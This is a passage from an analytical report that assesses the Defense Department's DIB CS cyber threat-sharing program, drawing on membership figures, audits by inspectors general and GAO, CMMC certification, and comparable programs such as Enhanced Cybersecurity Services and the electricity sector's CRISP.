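Since the 2011 trial, the Defense Department has mostly published figures such as how many companies have joined the DIB CS Program and how many warnings DC3 has sent them, which are easier to collect than the number of attacks prevented. Membership has grown much more slowly than the department expected when it dropped the clearance requirement in 2024. DC3 sends a great deal of threat information, but its published figures don't show how much of it members use or how many break-ins it stops.

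### Members and eligible companies

| Period | Companies that could join | Estimated number | Members | Share that had joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Cleared defense contractors able to safeguard classified information | 2,650 | No figure | |
| 2015 | All cleared defense contractors | 8,500 | No figure | |
| 2022 to early 2024 | All cleared defense contractors | 12,000 | About 1,000 | About 8% |
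| August 2026 | Any defense contractor with covered defense information on an unclassified system | Up to 80,000 | Over 1,300 | About 1.6% |

The estimates of eligible companies and the early 2024 membership count come from the notice behind the current eCFR text. The latest count comes from Kalka's slides of August 2026. Membership rose by about 30% between the last two rows, but the number of eligible companies rose nearly sevenfold, so the share of eligible companies that had joined fell sharply.

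The 1.6% share is probably too low. The department's figure of 80,000 is the maximum number of contractors with the 72-hour reporting clause in their contracts, and the department acknowledged that the clause does not prove a company holds covered defense information. If only half of them do, the share is a little over 3%. The share would be 8% again only if about 16,000 companies were eligible.

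Nobody has a full list of defense suppliers to check this against, partly because large contractors treat their suppliers' names as trade secrets. In *Unclassified and Secure*, a study for the nonprofit RAND Corporation, Gonzales, Harting and colleagues (2020) estimated that there were about 72,000 defense firms. They counted the 63 companies with more than $500 million a year in defense revenue and assumed that the ratio of small to large firms was the same in the defense industry as in the whole US economy. This method is rough, and they noted that others put the total nearer 100,000.

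The membership counts are also imprecise. In a June 2024 fact sheet, DC3 (2024) claimed "over 1,100" partners, but that figure may include government agencies as well as contractors. In April 2026, DC3 advertised a network of "over 1,200 industry peers", and the following month Host reported 1,300. Either about 100 companies joined within weeks or DC3 updates its round numbers infrequently. Kalka's slides also include members' subsidiaries and security providers among the participants, so the program may reach more companies than the membership counts include.

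### Growth since the 2024 rule

The department expected about 1% of eligible companies to join each year until 10% had joined. Starting from 980 members, it forecast 1,780 at the end of the first year, 2,580 at the end of the second, and 8,000 by the ninth. When the second year ended in April 2026, the program had between 1,200 and 1,300 members, about half the forecast. It had added around 300 companies rather than the expected 1,600.

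DC3 stopped admitting companies for part of this time. Host reported in May 2026 that DC3 was looking for new members after "a brief pause", but gave no dates or reason. The announcement that DC3 was welcoming new organizations, dated April 3, 2026 on its *Partnership Ecosystem* page, does not explain the pause either. DC3 may have lacked the staff to process applications or been changing its enrollment system, but these are guesses.

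A brief pause cannot account for most of the shortfall. The program was nearly 1,300 members behind the forecast. At the expected 800 new members a year, DC3 would have had to admit no one for about 19 months of the two years to fall that far behind.

The forecast itself was probably the larger problem. The department took the 1% rate from the program's previous expansion, when every eligible company had a clearance, and applied it to a population in which most companies had none. The record of applications gave little reason to expect 800 new members a year:

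| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 80 | 266 |
| Share from ineligible contractors | 10% | 45% |
| Eligible applicants (calculated) | 72 | 146 |
| Ineligible applicants (calculated) | 8 | 120 |

Applications from eligible companies doubled in six years, while those from ineligible companies rose fifteenfold. The clearance requirement was keeping out companies that wanted to join, as the department had said. But admitting every applicant in 2022 would have added only 266 members, a third of the annual growth DC3 later forecast.

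Membership has grown by roughly 125 companies a year since early 2024, slightly fewer than the number of eligible companies that applied in 2022. So there is little sign yet that opening the program to uncleared companies has sped up its growth. But this is net growth, so many companies may have joined while others left.

### Why small contractors stay out

RAND's study predates the 2024 rule, but most of the obstacles it describes are unrelated to clearances. Gonzales and colleagues estimate that more than 99% of defense firms are small, which they define as having less than $100 million in annual revenue. They found that the program had "proven more exclusive than inclusive".

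They emphasized one obstacle to joining, the digital certificate. To use the program's portal, an employee needed either a certificate or a Common Access Card, the department's identity card for its own staff and some contractors. Many firms had neither. Although the price alone would not stop a company with a defense contract, a small firm has to learn that it needs a certificate and work out how to buy and install it before it sees any warnings.

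The rule that was supposed to remove this obstacle has only partly done so. The regulation no longer requires a certificate, but Kalka's slides still list one among the conditions for joining, and he told Host that it costs a few hundred dollars. According to its website, DC3 also requires one for a company's contact persons and for anyone reporting an incident. DC3 uses the certificates to exchange encrypted email with members.

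Some small suppliers may not know that they are part of the defense industry. RAND describes a firm that supplies an important technology to a mid-level contractor, which hides the firm's identity from the large contractor above it for competitive reasons. Nobody has told the small firm where its product ends up, so it has no reason to look for a defense program to join.

A small firm that joins may still be unable to use the information it receives. RAND judged that small firms probably have weak network defenses, install security updates late, and lack a system that collects the logs from all their computers and searches them for signs of attack. Such a system matters because many indicators arrive after the attack has started. If the 40-person maker of rotor brackets learns today that hackers have been using a particular server for the past month, it can block that server. But to find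 out whether any of its computers contacted the server last week, the firm needs last week's logs and someone who knows how to search them. Without both, it may not discover hackers who are still in its network and may already have switched to another server.

The tools and skilled staff cost thousands to millions of dollars, depending on the size of the company. RAND cited a 2019 assessment by the cybersecurity firm Sera-Brynn, which found that no defense contractor had fully implemented the roughly 100 security controls required by the department's contracts, and that the smallest companies had the most difficulty. A company that cannot afford the required controls is unlikely to hire an analyst to read voluntary threat reports.

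RAND also thought the portal probably lacked the most recent intelligence, which would give busy firms less reason to log in. RAND proposed a new program in which the department would buy security tools in bulk and provide them to small contractors for free or at a discount. In return, the contractors would send data from the tools, with personal and proprietary details removed, to a center that would watch for attacks across the industry. RAND expected this to be expensive and wanted to limit the full benefits to firms with important information.

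The evidence behind these findings is fairly thin. RAND spoke to a small sample of defense firms and to several security companies, including CrowdStrike and FireEye, that sell the kind of tools it recommended. It inferred much about small firms from estimates of their budgets. Still, its account fits the slow growth since 2024, when the clearance requirement ended but firms still faced the costs of using the information.

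### How many members receive classified information

The department's 2024 notice, Kalka's slides and Host's interview all give member counts, but none gives the number of members that receive classified information. DC3's *DCISE Fact Sheet* (2023) describes sharing "at both unclassified and classified levels" but does not break down membership by level.

Before April 2024 every member had a facility clearance, so at most about 1,000 members could have received the classified feed. The number was probably much lower, because many members would not have met the other conditions for electronic access. The department estimated that 2,650 cleared contractors could safeguard classified information in 2012, and that there were 8,500 cleared contractors in total in 2015. If the same share of members, about 31%, could safeguard classified information, around 310 could have received the feed. This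 estimate is very rough, because the department's two figures are three years apart and companies that join a threat-sharing program may be better equipped than average. The true number could easily be half or double that.

Members with access to the feed also may not read it. DC3 learned in 2017 that accounts can lapse unnoticed, when auditors prompted it to deactivate nearly half the accounts on its unclassified portal.

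The missing count of members who regularly use the Secret-level portal matters because people could cite the program as proof that the government can share secrets with more than a thousand companies. If only 50 use it, the DIB CS Program is mainly an unclassified warning service with a small classified service attached, and its total membership is little evidence of whether a classified channel would work for frontier AI developers. The program would be a much stronger precedent if 800 members used the portal.

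DC3 also has not published what share of the classified information reaches the other members in downgraded form. It says its reports to contractors include "downgraded classified information", meaning material that officials have moved to a lower level of classification or declassified. If DC3 can downgrade most of what is useful, a company loses little by not having a clearance.

### What members report to DC3

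The department assumed in 2024 that each member would send DC3 an average of five voluntary reports a year. That would come to 8,900 reports in the first year, with 1,780 members, and 40,000 a year with 8,000 members.

The best public count of actual reports is far smaller and comes from a 2018 audit by the DoD Inspector General, *DoD Actions to Implement the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Requirements*. The auditors reviewed all 90 incident reports that DC3 shared in 2016, along with 38 summaries from which DC3 had removed the companies' identities. Eighteen members filing five reports each would have produced 90 reports, and the program already had more than 18 members in 2009.

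The comparison has some weaknesses. The audit figure covers only reports that DC3 shared, and DC3 may have received others. Companies use the same form for voluntary and mandatory reports, so some of the 90 may have been mandatory, which would make the voluntary total even lower. Reporting may also have grown in the decade since. Kalka's slides mention an increase in early 2026 but give no numbers.

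Even so, these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large gap. The department used the figure of five to estimate companies' paperwork burden, and an agency doing that has reason to guess high. It put the cost to a company at $217.84 per report, or two hours of a security analyst's time. This is cheap for Lockheed Martin but less so for a firm with no security analyst. Reporting an attack that a company has already stopped also mostly benefits other members.

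DC3 staff told the auditors they could not ensure that companies were reporting every incident. Unreported incidents affect the quality of the information DC3 sends out, because members' reports are one of its few sources that commercial security firms cannot buy. If a campaign hits six contractors and only one reports it, DC3 may mistake it for an isolated attack.

### What DC3 sends to members

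According to Kalka, DC3 shared 1,260 threat products and 131,000 indicators with members and government agencies in fiscal year 2025, along with 132 "TIPPERs", short warnings about urgent threats. That averages about five products per working day and 360 indicators per calendar day.

The products listed on DC3's website include reports on particular hacker groups, analyses of the military technologies those groups are after, alerts about newly discovered software flaws, and a weekly list of indicators that companies can load into their defenses automatically. A long study of one hacker group and a one-page alert may each count as one product. This may be why DC3 described its output as "hundreds" of threat reports a year in its 2024 fact sheet but counted 1,260 products a year later. DC3 may also have produced more.

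Potomac Officers Club's *DCISE Cybersecurity Program Now Has 1000 Defense Contractor Partners* put the total at more than 13,000 threat reports when the thousandth member joined. By August 2026 the total had reached 17,525. DC3 has also spent more than 110,000 hours on free forensic and malware analysis for members since its partnership with contractors began in 2008. That averages about 6,000 hours a year over 18 years, roughly the work of three full-time analysts. Members get skilled help that many could not afford, but three analysts cannot examine many break-ins among 1,300 companies.

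DC3's automated blocking service, DCISE³ ("dice cubed"), deals more directly with the problems RAND described:

1. A member's firewall sends its logs to DC3. They list the outside addresses that have tried to connect to the company's network and those its own computers have contacted.
2. DC3's software gives each threat a score, using public information and information from the government.
3. If the score is high enough, the service blocks the threat automatically.

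The company does not need an analyst to read reports or enter addresses. It may not need to see the government's information either, because DC3 does the scoring. In this respect the service resembles the filtering in the 2011 trial. Kalka's slides do not specify whether the scoring uses classified information.

The service covers more than 350 firewalls and blocks 46,000 threats a month, or about four a day per firewall. A large company can have many firewalls, so at most about 350 members use the service, roughly a quarter of the total. Whether four blocks a day is a lot depends on what DC3 counts as a threat. Four blocked connections would be very few, because automated programs scan almost every firewall on the internet all day. But if a block means adding an address to a permanent list, each one might stop hundreds of later connections.

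As with Lynn's claim about the 2011 trial, it is also unclear how many of these threats the companies' own defenses would have stopped.

### The claim that 95% of the data is unique

According to Kalka's slides, "95% of our threat data is not commercially available". Host reported the claim once as "95 percent unique compared to commercial sources" and once as "up to 95 percent". The second wording would allow the usual figure to be much lower.

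The claim is plausible because DC3 gets information from government agencies and from contractors' confidential reports, neither of which is for sale. But DC3 has not explained which or how many commercial products it compared its data with, or what period it looked at. It is also unclear whether an indicator still counts as unique if a commercial firm publishes it a week later.

Being 95% unique is also less unusual than it sounds. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial vendors and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 hacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4.0%. By this measure, each vendor's data on those groups was about 96% unique compared with the other's.

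The overlap is probably low because each vendor learns about attacks mainly from its own customers and so sees only a small part of what hackers do. Hackers also change their addresses and files often, so two vendors can follow the same group and collect mostly different traces. The 95% figure is about what one would expect from any new source if DC3 compared its data with one or two commercial feeds, but it is more impressive if the comparison covered all the major feeds combined.

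A unique indicator is also not necessarily useful. Suppose DC3 sends the parts maker 100 addresses, 95 of which appear in no commercial feed. If hackers abandoned 60 of those 95 last month and used another 30 only against shipbuilders, the company gains five useful unique addresses. The 2011 evaluators used a better measure. They counted how many detected attacks depended on data that the companies lacked, and found 2 out of 52. Both figures could be accurate for the same feed, since most of its indicators could be new to a company and still play no part in most of the attacks the company detects.

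Timing may be a greater benefit. Host reported that members sometimes receive information before it becomes public. In the Bouwman study, when an indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, one vendor had it about a month after the other on average. A warning that arrives a month early could be valuable even if every commercial vendor eventually sells it. DC3 could measure how early its indicators are by recording when each one first appears in commercial feeds, but it has not published any such figures.

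### Savings and prevented attacks

The largest claim about prevented harm concerns a related service, the Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program. Outside researchers examine contractors' public websites for security flaws, and DC3 passes their findings to the contractors to fix. In 2025 the researchers reported 231 flaws and the contractors fixed 128. Kalka's slides put the savings at about $1.3 billion.

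IBM estimated the average cost of a data breach in the United States in 2025 at $10.22 million, and 128 times that is $1.308 billion. The calculation assumes that each of the 128 flaws would have led to a separate breach of average cost if the contractor had not fixed it.

This is very unlikely, given the kinds of flaws involved. DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026), which summarizes the same year's work, lists seven of the flaws as "open redirects". An open redirect lets someone write a link that appears to lead to a company's website but sends the visitor somewhere else. It helps hackers write convincing phishing emails but does not by itself let them into the company's files. Hackers would never have found some of the other flaws, or would have found several on the same website and used them in a single attack.

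In the same summary, DC3 estimates much lower savings of $2 million if companies had caught the attacks early and $97.7 million in the worst case. Both figures assume that hackers would have exploited every flaw once a year, which is generous. The $1.3 billion on the slides is about 13 times DC3's worst-case estimate and about 650 times its lower one.

The vulnerability program may still be well worth its cost. Contractors fixed 128 real flaws, and preventing even one serious breach could save millions of dollars. But fixing a flaw, sending a product or blocking an address does not necessarily prevent an attack.

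The department could better estimate how many attacks the program prevents by using information it already collects. DC3 receives mandatory reports of break-ins from both members and nonmembers, so it could compare how often hackers break into companies of similar size in each group. Members might appear to do worse because companies with more help detect more break-ins, so DC3 would also need to compare how long the hackers stayed and how much they took.

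The pause in admissions allows a fairer comparison. Companies that applied just before it and companies that had to wait were probably similar and equally keen to join, but only the first group received DC3's warnings during the pause. However, little more than a hundred companies join in a typical year, so the two groups may be too small to show any but a very large effect.

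## What inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office found

In 2017, nearly half the accounts on the unclassified side of DIBNet belonged to people who lacked the clearance that DC3 then required. The DoD Inspector General, an independent office that audits the department, found this while reviewing how the department carried out the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. DC3 closed the accounts, and the department eventually improved its sharing procedures. Audits of contractors have found that many file incident reports late and that every contractor in one small sample was missing basic security measures.

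### The accounts without clearances

Before the department dropped the clearance condition for members in 2024, DC3 required every user of the unclassified portal to have an active clearance. The auditors tested this as follows:

1. They obtained DC3's list of users, which had 881 active accounts on April 19, 2017.
2. They picked out the accounts with a visible gap in their records, such as a missing clearance level or an expired request to visit DC3. There were 290 of these.
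3. They chose 32 of the 290 and looked up each person in the department's clearance database.
4. Five of the 32 had no active clearance.

DC3's records listed two of the five with Top Secret clearances, but the entries had expired in early 2015. Another person did not appear in the clearance database.

Five out of 32 is 16%, but this percentage is weak evidence about the other accounts. The auditors deliberately started with suspicious records, so the share among all 881 users could have been lower. They also did not choose the 32 at random, so the percentage cannot be reliably applied even to the 290. The sample was still adequate for testing DC3's checks, because a single uncleared user with a working account would have shown that they could fail.

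DC3 then reviewed all 881 accounts and deactivated 429 of them, or 49%, because the users had no active clearance. The figure has no sampling error because the review covered every account, but the auditors took it from DC3 officials, so its accuracy depends on DC3 having checked the accounts correctly.

The full count also shows that DC3's records did not reliably show who had a clearance. The auditors had confirmed clearances for 27 of the 290 people with suspicious records, so at most 263 of the deactivated accounts could have come from that group. At least 166 must have come from the 591 accounts with no visible gap in their records. More than a quarter of the users in that second group therefore had no active clearance, unless some lost theirs between the two checks.

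This was a failure of access control, and it does not prove that classified information leaked. The accounts gave access only to the unclassified side of DIBNet, and the auditors did not test users of the Secret-level side. One of their footnotes mentions DC3 sharing classified information through the unclassified portal, but this is probably an error, because it contradicts their description of the two systems. They did not report that anyone had misused an account. Many of the 429 may have been employees who changed jobs without anyone telling DC3.

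Old accounts are dangerous because a former employee, or a hacker with that employee's stolen password, could use them to read warnings meant for members.

DC3 removed the five users immediately. It also built a new user database and told its staff to search it every day for expired clearances and close those users' accounts. Daily searches make sense because a clearance can lapse long after DC3 has checked it. The auditors made two other recommendations to DC3, but the public version of the audit omits their text, and DC3 had not responded to them when the audit came out in November 2018.

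### Speed, privacy and written procedures

The same audit did, however, conclude that DC3, NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's communications, had shared unclassified indicators promptly and without irrelevant personal details. The auditors read all 90 incident reports that DC3 shared in 2016, so the privacy finding is well supported for DC3 in that year. For the other two agencies, they read only 12 reports and 10 indicators.

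The finding on speed is weaker because the 2015 act does not define "timely". Under federal guidance, agencies should share indicators with one another as quickly as is "operationally practicable", so an agency whose approvals take three weeks could argue that it meets that standard.

DC3 and NSA also had adequate written procedures, while US Cyber Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency did not. The auditors blamed the department's Chief Information Officer, who had not issued a department-wide policy. All four organizations could name barriers to sharing when asked, but none had written them down or planned how to remove them. DC3 named the risk that incidents would go unreported. NSA's own storage procedures prevented it from receiving indicators through the Department of Homeland Security's automated exchange.

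The department-wide policy was still a draft in May 2022, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on DoD's Compliance With the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2022). The office reviewed eight defense organizations' answers about their work in 2019 and 2020 and found that four lacked sufficient procedures. The four included the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles facility clearances, but not DC3. None of the four had complete instructions for telling other agencies about known errors in indicators those agencies had received. Without a correction, a recipient may keep blocking a harmless address. All four agreed to fix their procedures.

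In December 2025, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* combined reviews by the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies. The inspectors general judged the procedures of all eight defense organizations sufficient for 2023 and 2024.

### No classified indicators in 2023 and 2024

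In the joint review, the inspectors general also concluded that the Defense Department shared no classified indicators or defensive measures with the private sector in 2023 or 2024. That finding is hard to reconcile with the usual description of the DIB CS Program. DC3's 2023 fact sheet, for example, describes sharing at both unclassified and classified levels.

There are at least three ways to explain the difference:

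- **DC3 may have shared only classified context.** The department's 2012 fact sheet described unclassified indicators accompanied by classified background. But the 2015 act defines an indicator broadly enough to include a hacker's methods, so much of that background would probably count as well.
- **The department may not have counted the program's classified side.** It bases Part 236 on other laws, so officials may have thought the question did not cover it. However, the inspectors general did count DIBNet's unclassified portal among the department's channels for sharing with companies.
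- **The classified side may have carried little or nothing.** This is the simplest reading, and no published figures contradict it.

The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Even if the first one is right, members with clearances received no secret addresses or file fingerprints to block during those two years. Their advantage over other members was background information.

The Defense Department did not authorize any clearances expressly for sharing threat information with companies. The Department of Homeland Security authorized them for 256 people in 2023 and 396 in 2024. The FBI authorized 12 in 2023 and 19 in 2024, although seven of the 19 people were still undergoing background investigations at the time of the review. The FBI can also give a company's staff short-term access after a shortened background check. Both Homeland Security and the FBI can clear people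 because they need to receive threat warnings, whereas a defense contractor normally gets its clearance through classified work.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has given up on classified indicators. In December 2023 it shut down Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which had grown out of the 2011 trial, and a similar system that protected civilian agencies. It had decided that using classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted". The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General did not publish the costs or successes behind this judgment. Still, the agency had run these systems for years and had no obvious reason to understate their value, and its decision is consistent with the evaluation of the 2011 trial.

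Other agencies described the same obstacles that contractors face. The Commerce and Justice departments could not move indicators from classified sources onto the unclassified systems where they were needed. The Treasury complained that threat information from other agencies was much less useful because it was usually classified, and that declassified versions often lacked context. One Treasury security team received some information weeks or months after the hackers had been active. A defense organization sometimes waited weeks for enough detail to act. These agencies had problems despite having cleared staff and secure networks, so a clearance alone would not solve the problem for a company.

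Companies have their own reasons for limiting what they share. According to the Justice Department, some fear that cooperating with law enforcement will bring regulatory trouble, or that sharing with other firms will raise antitrust questions. The Energy Department reported that its industry partners were tired of receiving so many indicators.

### Late and incomplete incident reports

DC3 also depends on what companies tell it, and the law does not guarantee that they tell it much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied a representative sample of contractors' mandatory 72-hour incident reports. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) gives these estimates for 2015 through 2021, each accurate to within about eight percentage points:

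| Mandatory incident reports | Share |
|---|---|
| Filed more than 4 days after discovery | 51% |
| Filed more than 20 days after discovery | 20% |
| Company did not know whether the attack had succeeded | 55% |
| Company did not know whether it affected covered defense information | 21% |
| No clear answer about which defense programs or systems were involved | 20% |
| Company later sent an update | 11% |

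GAO used four days as its cutoff because the records did not show the exact hour of discovery.

DC3 had followed its own process for handling the reports. Its officials thought it unrealistic to expect full information within three days, and contractors told GAO that the deadline was reasonable for a first report with limited detail. But few companies send the missing details later. DC3's analysts put a lot of work into trying to get them, and some companies do not reply.

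GAO's totals also cover voluntary reporting more fully than the 90 incident reports that DC3 shared in 2016. Between 2015 and 2021, DC3 received more than 1,500 mandatory reports and 4,371 voluntary ones, or about 620 voluntary reports a year. That averages about 0.6 a year per member if the program had 1,000 members throughout, and about 1.2 if it had only 500. Both rates are far below the five a year that the department later assumed.

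DC3 also did not receive some information from inside the department. The teams that defend military networks monitor contractors' connections to those networks, but they did not report the incidents they found there to DC3. DC3's officials told GAO they had not known that the teams were recording such incidents. The department agreed to consider who should receive this information.

### What auditors found on contractors' networks

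In 2018 the Secretary of Defense requested an audit of how well contractors protected sensitive unclassified information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reports the results. "Controlled unclassified information" is the government-wide term for unclassified material that needs protection, and it includes most covered defense information.

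The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defense contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because their contracts had expired or involved no such information, or because they kept it on government systems. They found weaknesses at the remaining nine, including weak passwords, unfixed known security flaws, failures to require multifactor authentication, and problems with reviewing network activity logs.

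The auditors did not choose the nine contractors at random, so the result does not give a failure rate for all contractors. If the sample had been random, finding weaknesses at all nine would suggest that at least about 70% of contractors had some weakness. Sera-Brynn's 2019 assessment, which RAND cited, also suggests that weaknesses were common. The inspector general's late 2023 special report, *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor Networks*, described similar failings across several audits.

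The department's contracts required the controls, but its contracting offices had no process for verifying that companies had them, before or after awarding a contract. The offices also did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

Suppose DC3 warns a maker of rotor brackets about a server that hackers are using to steal helicopter drawings, and the firm blocks it the same day. One of the firm's engineers uses the same short password for everything, and the firm requires only a password to log in. The hackers buy the password from a criminal who stole it elsewhere, log in from an address no one has flagged, and take the drawings, even though the warning was correct and the firm acted on it.

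Threat information adds little for such a firm, as it added little for the large contractors in the 2011 trial. The program probably helps companies in between the most, since they have decent defenses but no team to track hackers. No audit has estimated how many such companies there are.

Organizations with access to classified information do not always handle it carefully either. The DoD Office of Inspector General described a case in which classified material ended up on a contractor's network, a commercial cloud service and a webmail server. Neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which was responsible for the contract, acted promptly, and the material stayed unprotected on the cloud service and webmail server for almost two years.

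The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects cleared companies to catch this kind of problem, but it carries out less than 40% of required inspections, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). GAO also found that the agency conducted more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 violations. If those reviews are the inspections in question, it should have done more than 11,500. A program that shares classified information with more companies would add to the agency's work.

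### The turn to mandatory certification

The department responded to the 2019 audit by making companies prove they had the controls. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to that audit. Congress also required a common security framework for the industry in 2019, and the department established CMMC in 2020. After companies complained about its cost and complexity, the department simplified it and issued a final version in 2024.

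| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside assessor every three years if the information is defense-related, otherwise the company |
| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The Defense Department, every three years |

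Contractors have had to meet most of these requirements, the 15 and the 110, since 2016, but they largely attested to their own compliance. Now, if a contract requires a certification, a company cannot win it without one. The department began adding this condition to contracts on November 10, 2025, and plans to phase it in over three years. It estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

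The department still lets companies decide whether to receive its warnings through the DIB CS Program, but under CMMC it no longer lets them judge for themselves whether their basic defenses are good enough. This seems the right priority, since basic controls help against every attacker, not just the one a given indicator identifies.

It is less clear whether certification will work. GAO found that the department's plans covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy but lacked a plan for factors outside the department's control, above all a shortage of assessors. By December 2025, the program had 92 authorized assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. If all 80,000 contractors with the 72-hour reporting clause needed an outside assessment every three years, each organization would have to complete about 290 a year. Actual demand will be lower because many of those contractors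 do not hold the information in question, but even a quarter of that demand would require each organization to complete more than one assessment a week.

Officials told GAO that they could waive the assessments if problems arose. GAO objected that waivers would leave the shortage in place and that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the assessments. The department's guidance also rules out waivers for work that only cleared defense contractors can do.

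Small companies might also stop doing defense work rather than pay for an assessment. The requirements follow a 2020 edition of the underlying standard, even though a newer one came out in 2024. The CMMC office wanted 70% of the relevant acquisition staff, about 113,000 people, to take an introductory course within a year of the program's start, but 267 had completed it by September 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for outside risks.

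### Whether any audit measured break-ins

None of these audits measured whether the DIB CS Program reduces break-ins. The inspectors general mainly examined whether agencies followed the 2015 act and whether contractors followed their security rules, while GAO studied incident reports, clearances and certification. A GAO report from August 2012 dealt more directly with protecting defense contractors, but the department restricted it as sensitive until 2025. GAO describes it as a review of the department's and companies' efforts and of how the department managed risk, which suggests that it did not measure results either.

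Gaps in the incident reports would make it hard to compare break-ins at members and nonmembers. If GAO's estimates hold for all 1,500 mandatory reports, about 540 incidents are known to have been successful attacks, and the outcomes of about 820 are unknown. The unknown cases could easily reverse the comparison. An auditor would first have to find out from the companies what happened in those cases, some of which are now more than ten years old.

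## Similar programs at the National Security Agency and in other industries

Nobody has measured how many break-ins the DIB CS Program prevents, but other federal programs handle classified information differently and so offer some evidence about its design. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave classified indicators to internet providers instead of to the companies they served. Electric utilities send their network data to analysts who can compare it with intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) gives defense contractors free services that draw on what it knows. DHS also runs an exchange that contains no classified information.

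### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

After the 2011 trial, Homeland Security took over the work with internet providers and called it the Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot. ExecutiveGov reported that Representative James Langevin, who co-founded a congressional group on cybersecurity, thought the change could help the effort spread beyond defense. In February 2013, President Obama's Executive Order 13636 directed the department to extend the program to all 16 sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure, including energy, finance, healthcare and dams. The expanded program became Enhanced Cybersecurity Services.

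The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) dates the joint pilot to May 2012, but according to other accounts, the government made the pilot permanent that month. The service worked much like the pilot. Analysts at DHS's computer emergency team checked each indicator for relevance and personal information, then sent the approved ones over a classified link to internet providers that had passed a security review.

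Few people outside the government handled the indicators, so the department could share material up to Top Secret with further restrictions on access. DIBNet's classified side is only Secret-level, so a power company could benefit from more sensitive information than a cleared defense contractor can read there. The power company needed a contract with a provider and the department's confirmation that it counted as critical infrastructure, but it did not have to pass the security review itself. A company could also apply the indicators to its own network if it met the same security requirements as a provider.

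Despite these easy terms, only 40 organizations were taking part by May 2014. In March, participants had come from only three of the 16 sectors (defense, energy and communications). Only two providers were offering the service, and the department had added none since taking full charge of the program in February 2013.

The inspector general blamed the security review of providers and the marketing of the service. The review could take eight months. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or to use the indicators themselves, but most lacked the necessary security capabilities, and the department had too few experts to review many of them at once. The department relied mainly on the providers to find customers, while the providers thought the department should do more to promote the service. The inspector general warned that without new customers, providers might have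 no financial reason to take part.

Sharing the classified information with providers eased the clearance problem, because a few providers needed approval instead of thousands of customers. But each approval was slow, and a provider had to expect enough business to justify seeking one.

The indicators may not have been very useful. The department sent providers 50 to 60 of them three times a week, at most 180 in total. DC3 sent out about 2,500 a week in fiscal year 2025, but that was more than a decade later. One provider told the inspector general that some indicators were redundant and that most were unclassified and available from other sources.

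This was one provider's opinion, but there were only two providers, and it fits the 2011 finding that NSA's signatures rarely contained anything new to companies. The department could not refute it, because its analysts reviewed the classified indicators by hand and could not check whether they were accurate or unique to the program. The department told the inspector general that it had installed a system for managing them on its Top Secret network in May 2014. It defended keeping some human review to protect privacy and avoid blocking lawful communications.

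By May 2021, the service was open to every organization based in the United States, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran it for Homeland Security. CISA's fact sheet *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2021) lists a new option that analyzed records of network connections and alerted the customer to suspicious ones without blocking them. The three providers were AT&T, Lumen (formerly CenturyLink) and Viasat, although Viasat's listed email address was a Verizon one. So after ten years, the providers were still largely the companies from the 2011 trial.

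CISA closed its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program in December 2023 after judging that it was not worth the cost. The web page for the program's privacy assessment, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, is now in CISA's archive of outdated material.

The service may have closed even though its indicators were useful. Secure links, security reviews and cleared analysts cost much the same for 40 customers as for 4,000, so the service could have been uneconomic if enrollment stayed low. Congress had also directed the agency in fiscal year 2023 to provide critical infrastructure with commercial security services (CISA, 2025), which may have made the existing service easier to give up.

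The agency still gave companies some access to classified information. It maintained 1,819 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2023 and 1,991 in 2024, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). It seems to have decided that sharing this information with people was worthwhile, though loading it into filters was not.

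### The electricity sector's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) moves data from a company's network to people who can use the government's classified threat information, rather than moving that information closer to the network. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), a nonprofit that warns the electricity industry about threats, manages the program with the Energy Department.

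Suppose Chinese hackers have broken into a server at a utility and are controlling it through a hijacked home router in Ohio.

1. The utility has installed a device that collects data from its office network. The data include the server's nightly connections to the router, which look like an employee working from home.
2. Analysts compare the data with government intelligence and with data from other utilities. They draw on the Energy Department's national laboratories for this. They find that the router appears in an intelligence report and that a second utility has also been contacting it.
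3. They tell both utilities which connections to investigate, without explaining how the government knew about the router.
4. E-ISAC posts a version on its members' portal without naming either utility, so that companies outside the program can search for the same router.

A warning like this still reveals to the utilities that the government considers the router hostile. But the analysts can ask for permission to release only the secret addresses they have seen on a participant's network, rather than a whole list in case one appears there. This could ease, but not remove, the slow approvals that delay warnings in the DIB CS Program.

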